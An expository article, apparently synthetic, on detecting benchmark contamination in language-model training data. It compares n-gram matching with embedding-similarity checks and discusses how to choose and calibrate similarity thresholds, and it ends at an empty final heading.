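# Semantic-similarity checks for benchmark contamination, and how to tell reasoning gains from leaked knowledge

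## What is benchmark contamination, and what can a rise in score mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a language model (a program trained to produce text) can do and to compare models. GSM8K contains short arithmetic word problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. For each task, the model receives a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, writes a change, and passes only if all the hidden tests succeed (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

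Benchmark contamination is the presence of test items, or material equivalent to them, in a model's training data. Readers take a score on GSM8K as an estimate of how the model would do on arithmetic problems that were not in its training data, and the estimate fails if the test problems were in that data. Decontamination is the removal of training items that overlap with a benchmark.

### Where test content enters

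Training runs in stages, and test content can enter at any of them. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a useful example because the data for every stage is public (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Midtraining continues on a smaller, more selective mix, in this case 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and question answering.

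Most benchmarks are public, so a web crawl can easily pick them up. Much of the crawled text now also passes through a model before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a fleet of open models, drew on public web corpora, and about three quarters of the tokens kept from them were synthetic: rephrasings, translations into English, and question-answer pairs generated from web documents. If one of those web pages contained a test item, the training data could include a paraphrase or translation of it.

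In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked answers, which often come from another model, called the teacher. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assembled nine million examples from 17 public datasets for this stage of *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon. They found that the examples included problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that is also used as a benchmark.

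Preference training gives the model better and worse answers to the same prompt and pushes it toward the better ones. The prompts can include test questions, and developers have not always checked for them. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had not checked its human-feedback data, and that the data was small enough to be unlikely to contain any particular test question.

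In the reinforcement-learning stage of training, the model writes its own answers and a checker rewards the correct ones. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this stage a major potential source of contamination that researchers have largely overlooked. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3's Instruct models. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. Leakage at this stage may do less harm than leakage in fine-tuning, perhaps because the model gets a question and a reward but no written solution. In the experiments of *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), reinforcement learning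 on benchmark questions gave no significant advantage over training on clean data. Those runs were short, though, and longer ones could give a different result.

### Kinds of overlap

The ZebraLogic puzzles were exact duplicates, meaning the training data contained the test items word for word, apart from formatting. Other overlaps are less exact.

A paraphrase states the same problem in different words. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The test set includes "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and the training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" A translation states the same problem in another language, as when an MMLU question is translated into Chinese or a Python exercise is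 rewritten in Java.

Some training items repeat a test problem with new names and numbers. In a GSM8K test item, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The task is to find the sum of the father's and brother's current ages. In the training set, Diane is 16, and at 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. The answers differ (50 and 47), but the steps are identical. Yang and colleagues left open whether this is contamination, but they worried that a model trained on such items may memorise the solution and do poorly on problems outside the pattern.

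Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if its wording differs from the test item's but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Paraphrases and translations meet that condition, and the Diane problem seems to meet it too. Such duplicates are common in open training data and can raise scores.

Finally, the training data may contain the source material for a question but not the question itself. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported overlap with training text for 94 percent of the items in DROP, a reading-comprehension test. Every matching document contained only the source passage, not the questions or answers. This overlap is nearly harmless because the test includes the passage anyway.

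It is more harmful when the test does not include the source. One SWE-bench Verified task has hidden tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the bug report. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 recalled, in its written reasoning, that the software's developers had added this parameter around version 4.1, a fact contained in the release notes.

### Matching strings of words

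Most developers look for overlap by matching strings. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and an n-gram overlap check flags two texts that share one. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI counted a test item as "dirty" if it shared one n-gram with any training document. The n-gram was at most 13 words long, and shorter for datasets with short items, such as eight words for PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and two for anagrams. For GPT-4, in 2023, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character stretches from each test item, and searched the training data for any of them.

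Other developers chose different lengths. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists eight words for GPT-2 and PaLM, ten tokens for Llama 2 and eight tokens for Llama 3. The method is still in use. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes it as dominant because it is simple and scales well, and Chang and colleagues screened their fine-tuning data with 8-word phrases in 2026.

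It misses a rewording that Yang and colleagues made of a GSM8K test item. The original begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and the new version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". Janet "eats three for breakfast every morning" in the original and "consumes three of them for her morning meal" in the new version. In both, she also bakes with four eggs and sells the rest at two dollars each, so the answer is still 18 dollars. Yet the longest run of words the two texts share is only four words, such as "muffins for her friends", which is 20 characters without spaces. These lengths are far below the thresholds of 13 words and 50 characters. Lowering n to four would catch the pair, but it would also flag every other text that contains "at the farmers' market".

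Yang and colleagues found the same failure when they tested a 10-gram check on pairs of MMLU questions, half of them duplicates and half random. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are true duplicates) with recall (the share of true duplicates that the check flags). The check scored between 0.82 and 1, depending on the subject, when the duplicates were exact copies, and 0 when they were paraphrases or Chinese translations.

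String matching also flags pairs that aren't contaminated. For example, two unrelated group theory questions can produce a 10-gram match just because they share the same list of answer options. Chang and colleagues found 11,874 candidate matches with SWE-bench Verified that came from generic testing code, and kept them in the training data. On their mathematics and science benchmarks, an exhaustive 8-gram screen found 26 contaminated pairs. A search by meaning, followed by manual review, confirmed 42 more.

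### Five types, by the remedy they defeat

Sorting overlaps by their form helps someone building a detector, but a reader of a published score needs to know what could still be wrong after the developer's precautions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) therefore sorts contamination by the remedy that fails against each type. In this scheme, each type remains after at least the characteristic remedy for the type above it has been applied.

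| Type | What reaches the model | What closes it | Can a similarity check on training data detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording or language | Keeping the item private; decontamination | Yes, though translations need a multilingual embedding model |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | Control over sources; items that combine several sources | In part: it can retrieve the document but not settle whether the document gives the answer away |
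| Temporal | The outcome the item asks the model to predict | Items about matters still unresolved when training data ends | Rarely, since the fact may appear in unrelated wording |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items follow | Altered or regenerated items | Only close twins, such as the Diane problem |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | Isolation; review of the run's transcript | No |

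Paraphrases and translations count as direct contamination, because keeping the item private would have prevented them. Derivative contamination can happen even when the items are private. For example, a private clinical genomics test written from published case reports is compromised from the start if those reports are in the web crawl. In temporal contamination, a model may be asked to predict which gene causes a disease when its training data already includes the discovery. Distributional contamination is the hardest to identify. The items are new, but the template is so familiar that the model can skip the reasoning, and its score may drop if someone renames the characters or adds an irrelevant clause. Acquired contamination happens when a model with tools finds the answer while taking the test, for instance in a version history that includes the fix.

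Angulo and colleagues point out that overlap checks miss temporal and distributional contamination. The last column of the table applies their reasoning to checks that compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text to represent its meaning. These checks improve on string matching most for direct contamination, where they can catch rewordings that string matching misses.

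The boundaries between the types are not yet clear. When two outside coders applied the scheme to published evaluation documents, their median agreement was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mainly about whether a category applied at all. None of the 38 documents in the final count addressed all five types.

### Four explanations of a higher score

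Suppose a developer takes an existing model (the starting model) and trains it further, and the resulting model scores higher on a benchmark. At least four things could have happened.

The new training may have supplied facts, answers or solutions specific to the benchmark, which is called knowledge leakage. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it probed could reproduce the original human-written fix or verbatim details of the problem statement for certain SWE-bench Verified tasks. It also found signs that models succeed more often on problems they have seen, because they know details that the hidden tests require but the task description omits. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it, and stopped reporting the score.

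Developers usually hope that a rise in score reflects a reasoning gain, meaning that the model works through problems better without having learned new benchmark-specific content. Such a model keeps track of Janet's eggs more reliably, and would do the same for a newly written problem. Attributing a rise to better reasoning takes some care even with open data. To study reinforcement learning by itself, Ettinger and colleagues also checked their reinforcement-learning data against the pretraining and midtraining data and removed the overlap.

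A score can also rise through elicitation, in which training makes the model use knowledge or skill it already had. Chang and colleagues say that a strong fine-tuning stage "elicits much of the model's capability", which implies that much of the capability was there beforehand. This existing knowledge may include leaked test items. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, planted test items early in a long run of further pretraining. The resulting advantage faded almost to nothing, then returned after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on clean data.

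The fourth explanation is a change in answer format or length. A grading program has to find the answer in a response before marking it. If a model solves 60 of 100 problems but words ten of its correct answers in a way the program cannot parse, it scores 50. Training that only teaches the model to finish with a clean final line raises the score to 60 without changing its reasoning. The null rate, which is the share of responses that yield no valid answer, falls.

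Response length can affect scores because evaluators cap it. Another model wrote programming solutions for K2-Horizon's training data under a limit of 32,000 tokens, and 11 percent of the solutions reached it. On a test, a response that reaches the limit may be cut off before it gives an answer. Effects like these can be large. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which fixing the prompt template improved results more than reinforcement learning did.

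Developers also work on format deliberately, with good reason. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA built a financial training environment to target the capabilities that one public benchmark measures. It used the same tools in training and evaluation so that the formats would match. A higher score on that benchmark could come from better financial reasoning, familiarity with the tools, or both.

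A rise in score can have several causes at once. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, clean fine-tuning improved scores by 11.30 percent, and contaminating the fine-tuning data added another 8.82 percent on average across six benchmarks. The experimenters could separate the two amounts because they had trained both versions. An outsider with only the contaminated model would have seen one large improvement. Even the gain from clean fine-tuning could be a mixture of better reasoning, elicitation and format effects.

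A before-and-after comparison gives a single change in score, which can combine the effects of better reasoning, leaked knowledge, elicitation and format. These effects may not simply add together, because a model that reasons better may also make better use of a partly memorized solution. Filtering the new training data, or choosing it from a domain unrelated to the benchmark, can reduce knowledge leakage but doesn't remove the effects of elicitation and format.

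## How is training data compared with a benchmark by embedding similarity?

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more. Developers train an embedding model so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. To look for benchmark contamination, a developer embeds the training items and the test items with the same model, computes the cosine of the angle between each training embedding and each test embedding, and examines the pairs with the highest values. This can match an item about ducks that "lay" eggs with one about ducks that "produce" them.

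### Choosing and splitting the text

For a multiple-choice item, a developer can embed the question alone, the question with its options, or the question with its correct answer. Leaving out the options avoids the false matches that shared answer lists cause. But without its options, a question such as "Which of the following is correct?" could belong to any subject. Including the answer makes sense when the training data consists of worked solutions.

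Spiesberger and colleagues chose which parts of a benchmark item to embed based on the type of training data they were searching. MBPP, one of the benchmarks they used, contains short Python tasks, each with a description and a solution. They embedded descriptions and solutions separately to search pretraining data, where code often appears without any statement of the task. To search fine-tuning data, they embedded each description and solution together as one text, because that data pairs prompts with responses.

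It isn't always clear from a published account which text was embedded. *D-CoT* (Ubukata, 2026) filtered 5,181 synthetic training samples against two difficult question-answering benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Each sample has six fields, including a user's request, a good response and a deliberately flawed one. The paper names the embedding model but not the fields that were embedded. A teacher model wrote all six fields, so comparing only the requests could miss any benchmark material it repeated in a response.

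Long documents need to be split into chunks before embedding, because embedding models accept a limited length of text and a single embedding of a whole web page would mostly reflect the page's general subject. A test question copied into one paragraph would hardly affect it. Spiesberger and colleagues used chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, split the subtitles of 48 chess videos into 220-token chunks, each sharing 50 tokens with the next. This overlap keeps any passage of up to 50 tokens whole in at least one chunk.

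### From embeddings to a score

For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. A cosine of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose a test item has the embedding T = (2, 1, 2), and two training items have the embeddings A = (4, 4, 2) and B = (1, −2, 2). T and B have length 3, and A has length 6.

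- For T and A, the dot product is 8 + 4 + 4 = 16, so the cosine is 16 / (3 × 6) = 0.89.
- For T and B, the dot product is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, so the cosine is 4 / (3 × 3) = 0.44.

A is therefore the closer match. Real embeddings are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

Developers usually normalise the embeddings first by dividing each one by its length, so that its length becomes 1. T becomes (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) and A becomes (0.67, 0.67, 0.33). The cosine is then the dot product, which is faster to compute across millions of pairs.

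Some checks measure the straight-line distance between embeddings (the L2 distance) instead of the angle. For normalised embeddings the two are equivalent:

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

For normalised vectors, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × the cosine similarity, so the nearest pair by distance is always the nearest pair by cosine. In the example, T and A have a cosine similarity of 0.89, which gives a squared distance of 0.22 after normalisation. Without normalisation, the two measures can pick different training items. The original T is 3.6 from A but only 3.2 from B, so a distance search would pick B even though A is nearer by cosine.

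The formula lets us compare recent cosine checks with an influential early one. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), the paper that introduced the coding model phi-1, searched for similar programs by L2 distance between normalised embeddings. In one of its example pairs, two functions that return the sum and product of a list of numbers are 0.16 apart, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.987.

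Similarity scores from different embedding methods are not on a common scale. Zhao and colleagues compared 110 test questions with subtitle chunks in two ways. With TF-IDF vectors, which count the words in a text and give more weight to rare ones, the best match for each question averaged 0.10. When they compressed the same vectors to 128 numbers each, a technique called latent semantic analysis, the average for the same texts rose to 0.43.

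Two copies of the same embedding model can produce slightly different embeddings of the same text. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, sent 500 texts to two services running the same model. The average cosine similarity between the two embeddings of a text was 0.9947, whereas identical embeddings would have scored 1. The services agreed on five of six measures of search quality but differed significantly on the sixth, where the correct match and competing candidates had almost equal scores. Embedding the training data and the benchmark with the same installation is therefore safest.

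### Searching from the training side or the test side

After scoring the pairs, the developer keeps the highest score for each training item or each test item, depending on the purpose of the search. The developer can then flag every item above a threshold, or rank the matches and review those at the top.

To clean a training set, a developer finds the test item nearest to each training item and removes the training items that are too similar to their matches. Ubukata's filter worked this way and removed 102 samples for their similarity to MMLU-Pro questions.

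To judge how far to trust a benchmark score, researchers search the training data for the items nearest to each test item by embedding similarity. This gives them a list of test items that may have appeared in the training data. Zhao and colleagues searched this way, as did Spiesberger and colleagues.

Searching from the training side and searching from the test side find the same pairs if the developer flags every pair above a threshold. The results can differ if each search keeps only the best match for each item. Suppose the training data contains five paraphrases of one test question. A search from the training side should find all five, since that question is the nearest test item to each of them. A search from the test side finds only the closest paraphrase, and removing it leaves the other four in the training data. Yang and colleagues kept one match per test item when they searched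 CodeAlpaca, a synthetic coding dataset, for problems from the HumanEval coding benchmark. They found rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems. The training data could contain more than 21 rewordings, since this figure counts only the affected test problems.

Checking more of the training items nearest to each benchmark item finds more duplicates. For CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of 28.4 percent of the problems when they checked only the nearest training item, and of 75.9 percent when they checked the nearest 100 in each training dataset.

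In the phi-1 experiments, researchers removed between 42,500 and 354,000 of about 880,000 training exercises, depending on how strict the check was. They also scored HumanEval problems that had a close match in the training data separately from those that did not.

Some papers give only a summary figure for two whole datasets. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which tests how well models cope with irrelevant material in a prompt, compares the questions in its training and test data separately from the irrelevant material. The similarity was 24.1 percent for the questions and between 15.1 and 31.4 percent for the different kinds of irrelevant material. Separating the two is sensible because long irrelevant passages could otherwise outweigh a short question in the comparison. But if these figures are averages, they could stay low even if a few pairs were nearly identical. The paper rules out identical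 questions with a separate check.

### Cost

Yang and colleagues compared the computation needed by four methods of checking M training items and N test items for contamination.

| Method | What it requires | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | Training data | MN |
| Embedding similarity | Training data | MN + M + N |
| Decoding matching: see whether the model can complete a partial test item | The model | N |
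| Influence functions: estimate how much each training item affects the model on a test item | Training data and the model | M² + MN |

In the row for embedding similarity, M + N is the number of runs of the embedding model, and MN is the number of comparisons between finished embeddings. A run takes far more computation than a comparison, which needs only a few hundred or thousand multiplications. In practice, most of the computation goes into embedding the training data. The developer can store those embeddings, so checking another benchmark later requires embedding only the new test items.

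Embedding search also makes closer review practical. In one sample of web code, Yang and colleagues searched about 1.6 million items, which form 266 million pairs with the 164 HumanEval problems. Asking a large language model about every pair would be impractical. If the search keeps only the nearest training item for each problem, the model has just 164 pairs to review.

Pretraining data is still hard to check in full because there is so much of it. Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model with eight billion parameters to embed about 260 GB of text in about two days on eight H100 chips. This covered all the fine-tuning, preference and reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3's Instruct models, but only 1 percent of the pretraining and midtraining data. The later-stage datasets total less than 5 GB, so almost all the computing time went to the 1 percent sample. Embedding the rest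 would have taken roughly a hundred times as long, which the researchers could not afford.

### What the score reflects and what it misses

Embedding similarity reflects a problem's topic and wording more closely than its logic. Rashid and Kellis tested this with 500 competition mathematics problems and 117,088 candidates. The candidates included disguised but equivalent versions of each problem, as well as decoys that kept the wording but changed the mathematics. In one case, a copy of the problem with a single inequality reversed scored 0.860, while a true equivalent with renamed variables scored 0.821 and ranked fourth.

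When the disguise was heavy, neither of the two embedding models tested ever ranked the true equivalent first. One model placed it in the top ten for 55 percent of the problems and the other for 21 percent. The test is deliberately harsh, since ordinary training data doesn't contain a decoy for every problem. But *MathNet* (2026), which introduced the collection, reports that even the strongest embedding models put an equivalent problem first only about 5 percent of the time. It attributes many of the failures to matching on keywords such as "triangle" or "polynomial".

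Changed numbers are hard for a similar reason. One MMLU question asks whether every group of order 42 has a normal subgroup of order 7, and whether every such group has one of order 8. The two statements differ by one digit, but only the first is true. An embedding model would probably give them nearly the same embedding. It would probably also give a high score to the age problems about Emil and Diane, which is useful because their solution steps are the same. The similarity score alone doesn't show whether a small change in the text changes the solution.

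An embedding model trained mainly on one language fails to match questions with their translations. Yang and colleagues translated MMLU questions into Chinese and found that a model without multilingual training missed nearly all the matches, while a multilingual one found most of them. But the multilingual model did badly on English paraphrases of US history questions.

Translating a program into another programming language also makes it harder to detect. Yang and colleagues rewrote Python solutions in C and JavaScript, and embeddings from CodeLlama, a model trained on code, detected these versions much less reliably than Python rewordings. A small text-embedding model did better, but its accuracy also fell. The C versions were slightly harder to detect than the JavaScript ones, perhaps because JavaScript's syntax is closer to Python's.

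The same problem can also appear in two different settings. One HumanEval task is to find the two numbers in a list that are closest to each other. An exercise in phi-1's training data is to find the two closest holes on a line. Both solutions sort the list and compare neighbours, but the descriptions share few words.

To catch such pairs, the phi-1 researchers also compared abstract syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its comments or variable names. By that measure the two solutions match completely. Ravaut and colleagues describe another approach to code, which takes the higher of two scores, one from edit distance and one from a tool that measures program similarity. Neither method is easy to apply to word problems, which have no syntax tree that exposes the solution.

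Rashid and Kellis measured how much a change of story matters outside mathematics, using records of an AI agent doing household tasks in a simulator, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Given a new task, the best embedding model ranked a record of the same type of task first 75 percent of the time. But the model was mostly matching the names of objects and containers. When Rashid and Kellis counted only records in which both differed from those in the new task, the figure fell to 11 percent, below the 14 percent expected from picking a record at random.

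### Combining several checks

Because each method has different weaknesses, some developers combine them. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, created 1,535 tasks to train an agent that works through a computer's command line. They compared these with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using each item's full task description or user request and leaving out the reference answers.

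They began with exact matching. After converting the text to lower case and standardising its characters, they searched for identical descriptions and for shared runs of 13 or 14 tokens, and found none.

Next they looked for near-duplicates in three ways. They measured the share of five-token runs that two descriptions have in common (their Jaccard similarity) and the cosine between TF-IDF vectors built from single words and pairs of words. They also searched for shared runs of eight tokens, keeping mathematical symbols intact. For each group of benchmarks, they took the top ten pairs by TF-IDF and the top five by each of the other measures. After removing repeats, they had 190 pairs.

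Finally, an LLM judge compared the goals, starting conditions, data and requirements of the two descriptions in every pair. Shared tools or subject matter did not count as contamination, but a task with only the names changed did. The judge labeled no pairs as contaminated or uncertain, so the researchers kept all 1,535 tasks.

Only the final step of this pipeline, the judge, compares meaning. The earlier steps match shared words or symbols and use no neural embeddings, so a thorough paraphrase or a translation might never reach the judge. The search was also shallow for the larger benchmarks, because the limits applied to each group and not to each test item. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and the judge reviewed 15 pairs involving them. This may matter little, because command-line tasks are unlikely to duplicate school arithmetic. It matters more for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line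 tasks much closer to the training data, where the judge reviewed 19 pairs for each of the three versions.

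## What does a similarity threshold mean?

A threshold is the similarity above which a developer flags a pair, removes the training item or sends it for review. The chance that two texts with a cosine of 0.8 are duplicates depends on the embedding model, the subject matter, the length of the texts and how many texts the developer searched. A cosine of 0.8 does not mean that this chance is 80 percent, or that the texts are 80 percent the same.

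### Published cut-offs

Developers have chosen very different thresholds. Ubukata removed synthetic training samples that scored above 0.55 against a test question. In *From Amateur to Master*, Neema, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) generated textbooks on subjects where a small model lagged on MMLU, such as microeconomics, and removed only text that scored above 0.9 against MMLU.

Other developers used a cut-off to find suspicious pairs. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, 2025) searched public fine-tuning datasets for benchmark questions while building a cybersecurity chat model at Cisco. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (*IronLLM*, 2026), who describe a small model for robots and cars, sent similar pairs to an LLM judge and then to human reviewers. He, Chen and colleagues (*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, 2026) had the related aim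 of finding news claims that a language model could fact-check from memory.

| Work | Cut-off and embedding model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ubukata | 0.55 with all-mpnet-base-v2 | Remove training samples close to MMLU-Pro or GPQA |
| He and colleagues | 0.6 with Gemma-Emb-0.3B or Qwen3-Emb-0.6B | Flag claims whose evidence a model already knows |
| Yang, Jiao and colleagues | 0.8 with sentence embeddings | Choose fine-tuning instructions for review |
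| Weerawardhena and colleagues | 0.8 to 0.95 with a Sentence Transformer model | Find benchmark questions in public fine-tuning data |
| Neema and colleagues | 0.9 | Remove generated textbook passages close to MMLU |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | 0.5 with two small text-embedding models | Test the detection of reworded MMLU questions |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | 0.6 with one of those models, 0.9 with CodeLlama | Test the detection of rewritten HumanEval solutions |

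Thresholds differ partly because some datasets would lose more useful data to wrong removals than others. Ubukata's training data was about subjects far from the benchmarks, so a low cut-off removed only 2 percent of the samples. A microeconomics textbook resembles MMLU's microeconomics questions throughout, so a low cut-off could have deleted much of it. However, a cut-off as high as 0.9 may leave paraphrases in.

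*IronLLM* also uses 0.8 as a threshold on two unrelated measures. For pretraining data, the developers scored each document by the five-word sequences it shared with a test item, giving rarer sequences more weight. The question counted for three quarters of the score and the answer for one quarter, and they treated a document scoring 0.8 or above as contaminated. For fine-tuning data, a cosine similarity above 0.8 only triggered a review.

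### Why the scale shifts

A simplified case shows why two embedding models can give the same pair very different scores. Suppose that every embedding from a model has length 1 and contains the same shared component, alongside a part that varies with the meaning of the text. If the shared component makes up a fraction m of the squared length, then

cos(a, b) = m + (1 − m) × r

where r is the cosine between the varying parts. With no shared component, two unrelated texts (r = 0) score 0. With m = 0.6 they score 0.6, and a pair with r = 0.55 scores 0.82. The two models would rank all pairs identically. Yet a cut-off of 0.55 would select fairly close matches in the first model and flag even unrelated texts in the second.

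Real models are less tidy, but Yang and colleagues met the same problem in 2023. On HumanEval they set the cut-off at 0.9 for CodeLlama embeddings and at 0.6 for a small text-embedding model called multi-qa-MiniLM. Their F1 scores show what those cut-offs let through. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of duplicates flagged, FP the number of other pairs flagged and FN the number of duplicates missed. Each test had 100 duplicates and 100 random pairs. When the duplicates are exact copies, their cosine is 1 and the filter flags all of them, so F1 = 200 / (200 + FP). CodeLlama's score of 0.966 therefore implies about 7 false alarms in 100 random pairs, even at 0.9. The smaller model's score of 0.985 implies about 3, at 0.6.

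A borrowed cut-off can also miss almost every duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues ran UniXcoder, a code-embedding model, on the MBPP duplicates they had confirmed, with a cut-off of 0.8. This removed 0.20 percent of them.

Even with the same embedding model, similarity scores depend on subject matter. Weerawardhena and colleagues raised their cut-off from 0.75 to 0.8 because unrelated security texts already scored high against each other. They suggest that embedding models are trained on too little security text to separate its topics finely, and that shared vocabulary may raise scores even when the content differs. One match above 0.75 paired a benchmark question about the security risk of comparing strings with "==" with a request to explain "==" and "===" in JavaScript. Logic puzzles have a similar problem. Apart from the true duplicates, most of the high-scoring matches that Spiesberger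 and colleagues found for ZebraLogic were much easier puzzles of the same type.

Weerawardhena and colleagues also set an upper limit of 0.95, reasoning that exact matching already catches anything closer. Their string check flags an item only if more than half of its tokens fall in eight-token runs that match a training text. Both checks would miss a light rewording that breaks up those runs but still scores 0.96.

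Even after a developer splits long documents into chunks, the text around a copied question lowers its score. As a rough model, treat the embedding of a chunk as a weighted average of two embeddings at right angles, one for a copied test question and one for the unrelated text around it. If the question makes up a share p of the chunk, its cosine with the whole chunk is

p / √(p² + (1 − p)²)

A question that fills half the chunk scores 0.71, and one that fills a fifth of it scores 0.24. To reach 0.55, a question would have to fill about 40 percent of the chunk. Embedding models do not take simple averages, so the exact figures will differ. Still, a cut-off tuned on pairs of short questions is likely to miss a word-for-word copy inside a long chunk.

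### Calibrating a cut-off

To learn what a cut-off means in a given setting, someone has to label pairs and count the duplicates at each level of similarity. Spiesberger and colleagues did this on the largest scale. For each problem in MBPP and CodeForces, they took pairs from the most similar 0.1 percent of the training texts and had an LLM judge label them. They then grouped 128,408 pairs into 30 bands by similarity.

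Fewer than 1 percent of the pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share of duplicates rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and was between 60 and 85 percent above 0.8. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a practical cut-off between 0.5 and 0.6, around where the share rises fastest.

No point on this curve separates duplicates from other pairs. Even above 0.8, the judge labeled between 15 and 40 percent of the pairs as non-duplicates. A high cut-off can also miss most of the duplicates, because very high scores are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 pairs score between 0.5 and 0.6 and 30 percent of them are duplicates, while 500 pairs score above 0.8 and 70 percent of them are duplicates. A cut-off of 0.8 would catch 350 duplicates and miss 3,000 in the lower band alone.

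The curve describes one embedding model, llama-embed-nemotron-8B, on two programming benchmarks. It is least certain at the top, where there are few pairs. The judge also missed some duplicates, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. Ubukata's 0.55 falls in the suggested range, but that doesn't show it was well chosen, because Ubukata used a different embedding model on different kinds of text and gives no calibration for the figure. With that model, 0.55 could be a much stricter or much looser threshold.

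He and colleagues calibrated their cut-off of 0.6 against human judgement. They asked a language model to write a fact-checking article about a claim from memory, extracted the pieces of evidence from it, and matched them one to one with the evidence in a professional fact-checker's article. The score is the total similarity of the matched pieces divided by the number of pieces in the professional article. If that article has four pieces and the model's article matches three of them at 0.8 and misses the fourth, the score is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. The cut-off therefore applies to this combined score, not to the similarity of any single pair of texts, and the score does not directly measure overlap between training data and test items.

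Two annotators labelled 180 claims, agreeing on 97.8 percent and settling the rest by discussion. He et al. then tried similarity cut-offs from 0 to 1. Agreement with the human labels was highest at a cut-off of about 0.6 for both embedding models, reaching 75.6 percent for Gemma-Emb-0.3B and 82.2 percent for Qwen3-Emb-0.6B.

These figures are less impressive than they look. He and colleagues estimated that 17 to 29 percent of recent claims were potentially contaminated, depending on the language model. If the share among the 180 labelled claims was similar, a rule that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotators on 71 to 83 percent of them. They also chose the cut-off using the same claims on which they measured agreement, which tends to inflate the result. Precision and recall on new claims would be more informative.

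### One cut-off across subjects

Yang and colleagues tested one cut-off, 0.5, on three MMLU subjects. They used multi-qa-MiniLM, which has no multilingual training, and a second model with multilingual training. The table gives their F1 scores for three kinds of duplicate. The last column gives the number of false alarms implied by the scores for exact copies.

| Subject | Embedding model | Exact copies | English paraphrases | Chinese translations | False alarms in 100 random pairs |
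|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | multi-qa-MiniLM | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.179 | 2 |
| Abstract algebra | Multilingual | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.939 | 13 |
| Sociology | multi-qa-MiniLM | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.020 | 1 |
| Sociology | Multilingual | 1 | 0.985 | 1 | 0 |
| US history | multi-qa-MiniLM | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0 | 4 |
| US history | Multilingual | 0.990 | 0.111 | 0.985 | 2 |

With the multilingual model, the same cut-off produced 13 false alarms in abstract algebra and none in sociology. If the random pairs stayed the same from one test to the next, the scores imply that the model caught 99 of 100 paraphrases in abstract algebra, 97 in sociology and only 6 in US history. It caught 99 of the Chinese translations of the US history questions, so it was not generally weak on that subject.

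Moving the cut-off helps one subject at the expense of another. Yang and colleagues plotted the similarities between different questions within each subject and found that the ranges differed greatly between subjects. At 0.8, a filter might work well for abstract algebra but would have trouble finding reworded sociology questions. At 0.4, it would raise many false alarms in algebra. A benchmark such as MMLU, with 57 subjects, may therefore need several cut-offs.

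### Rare duplicates and false alarms

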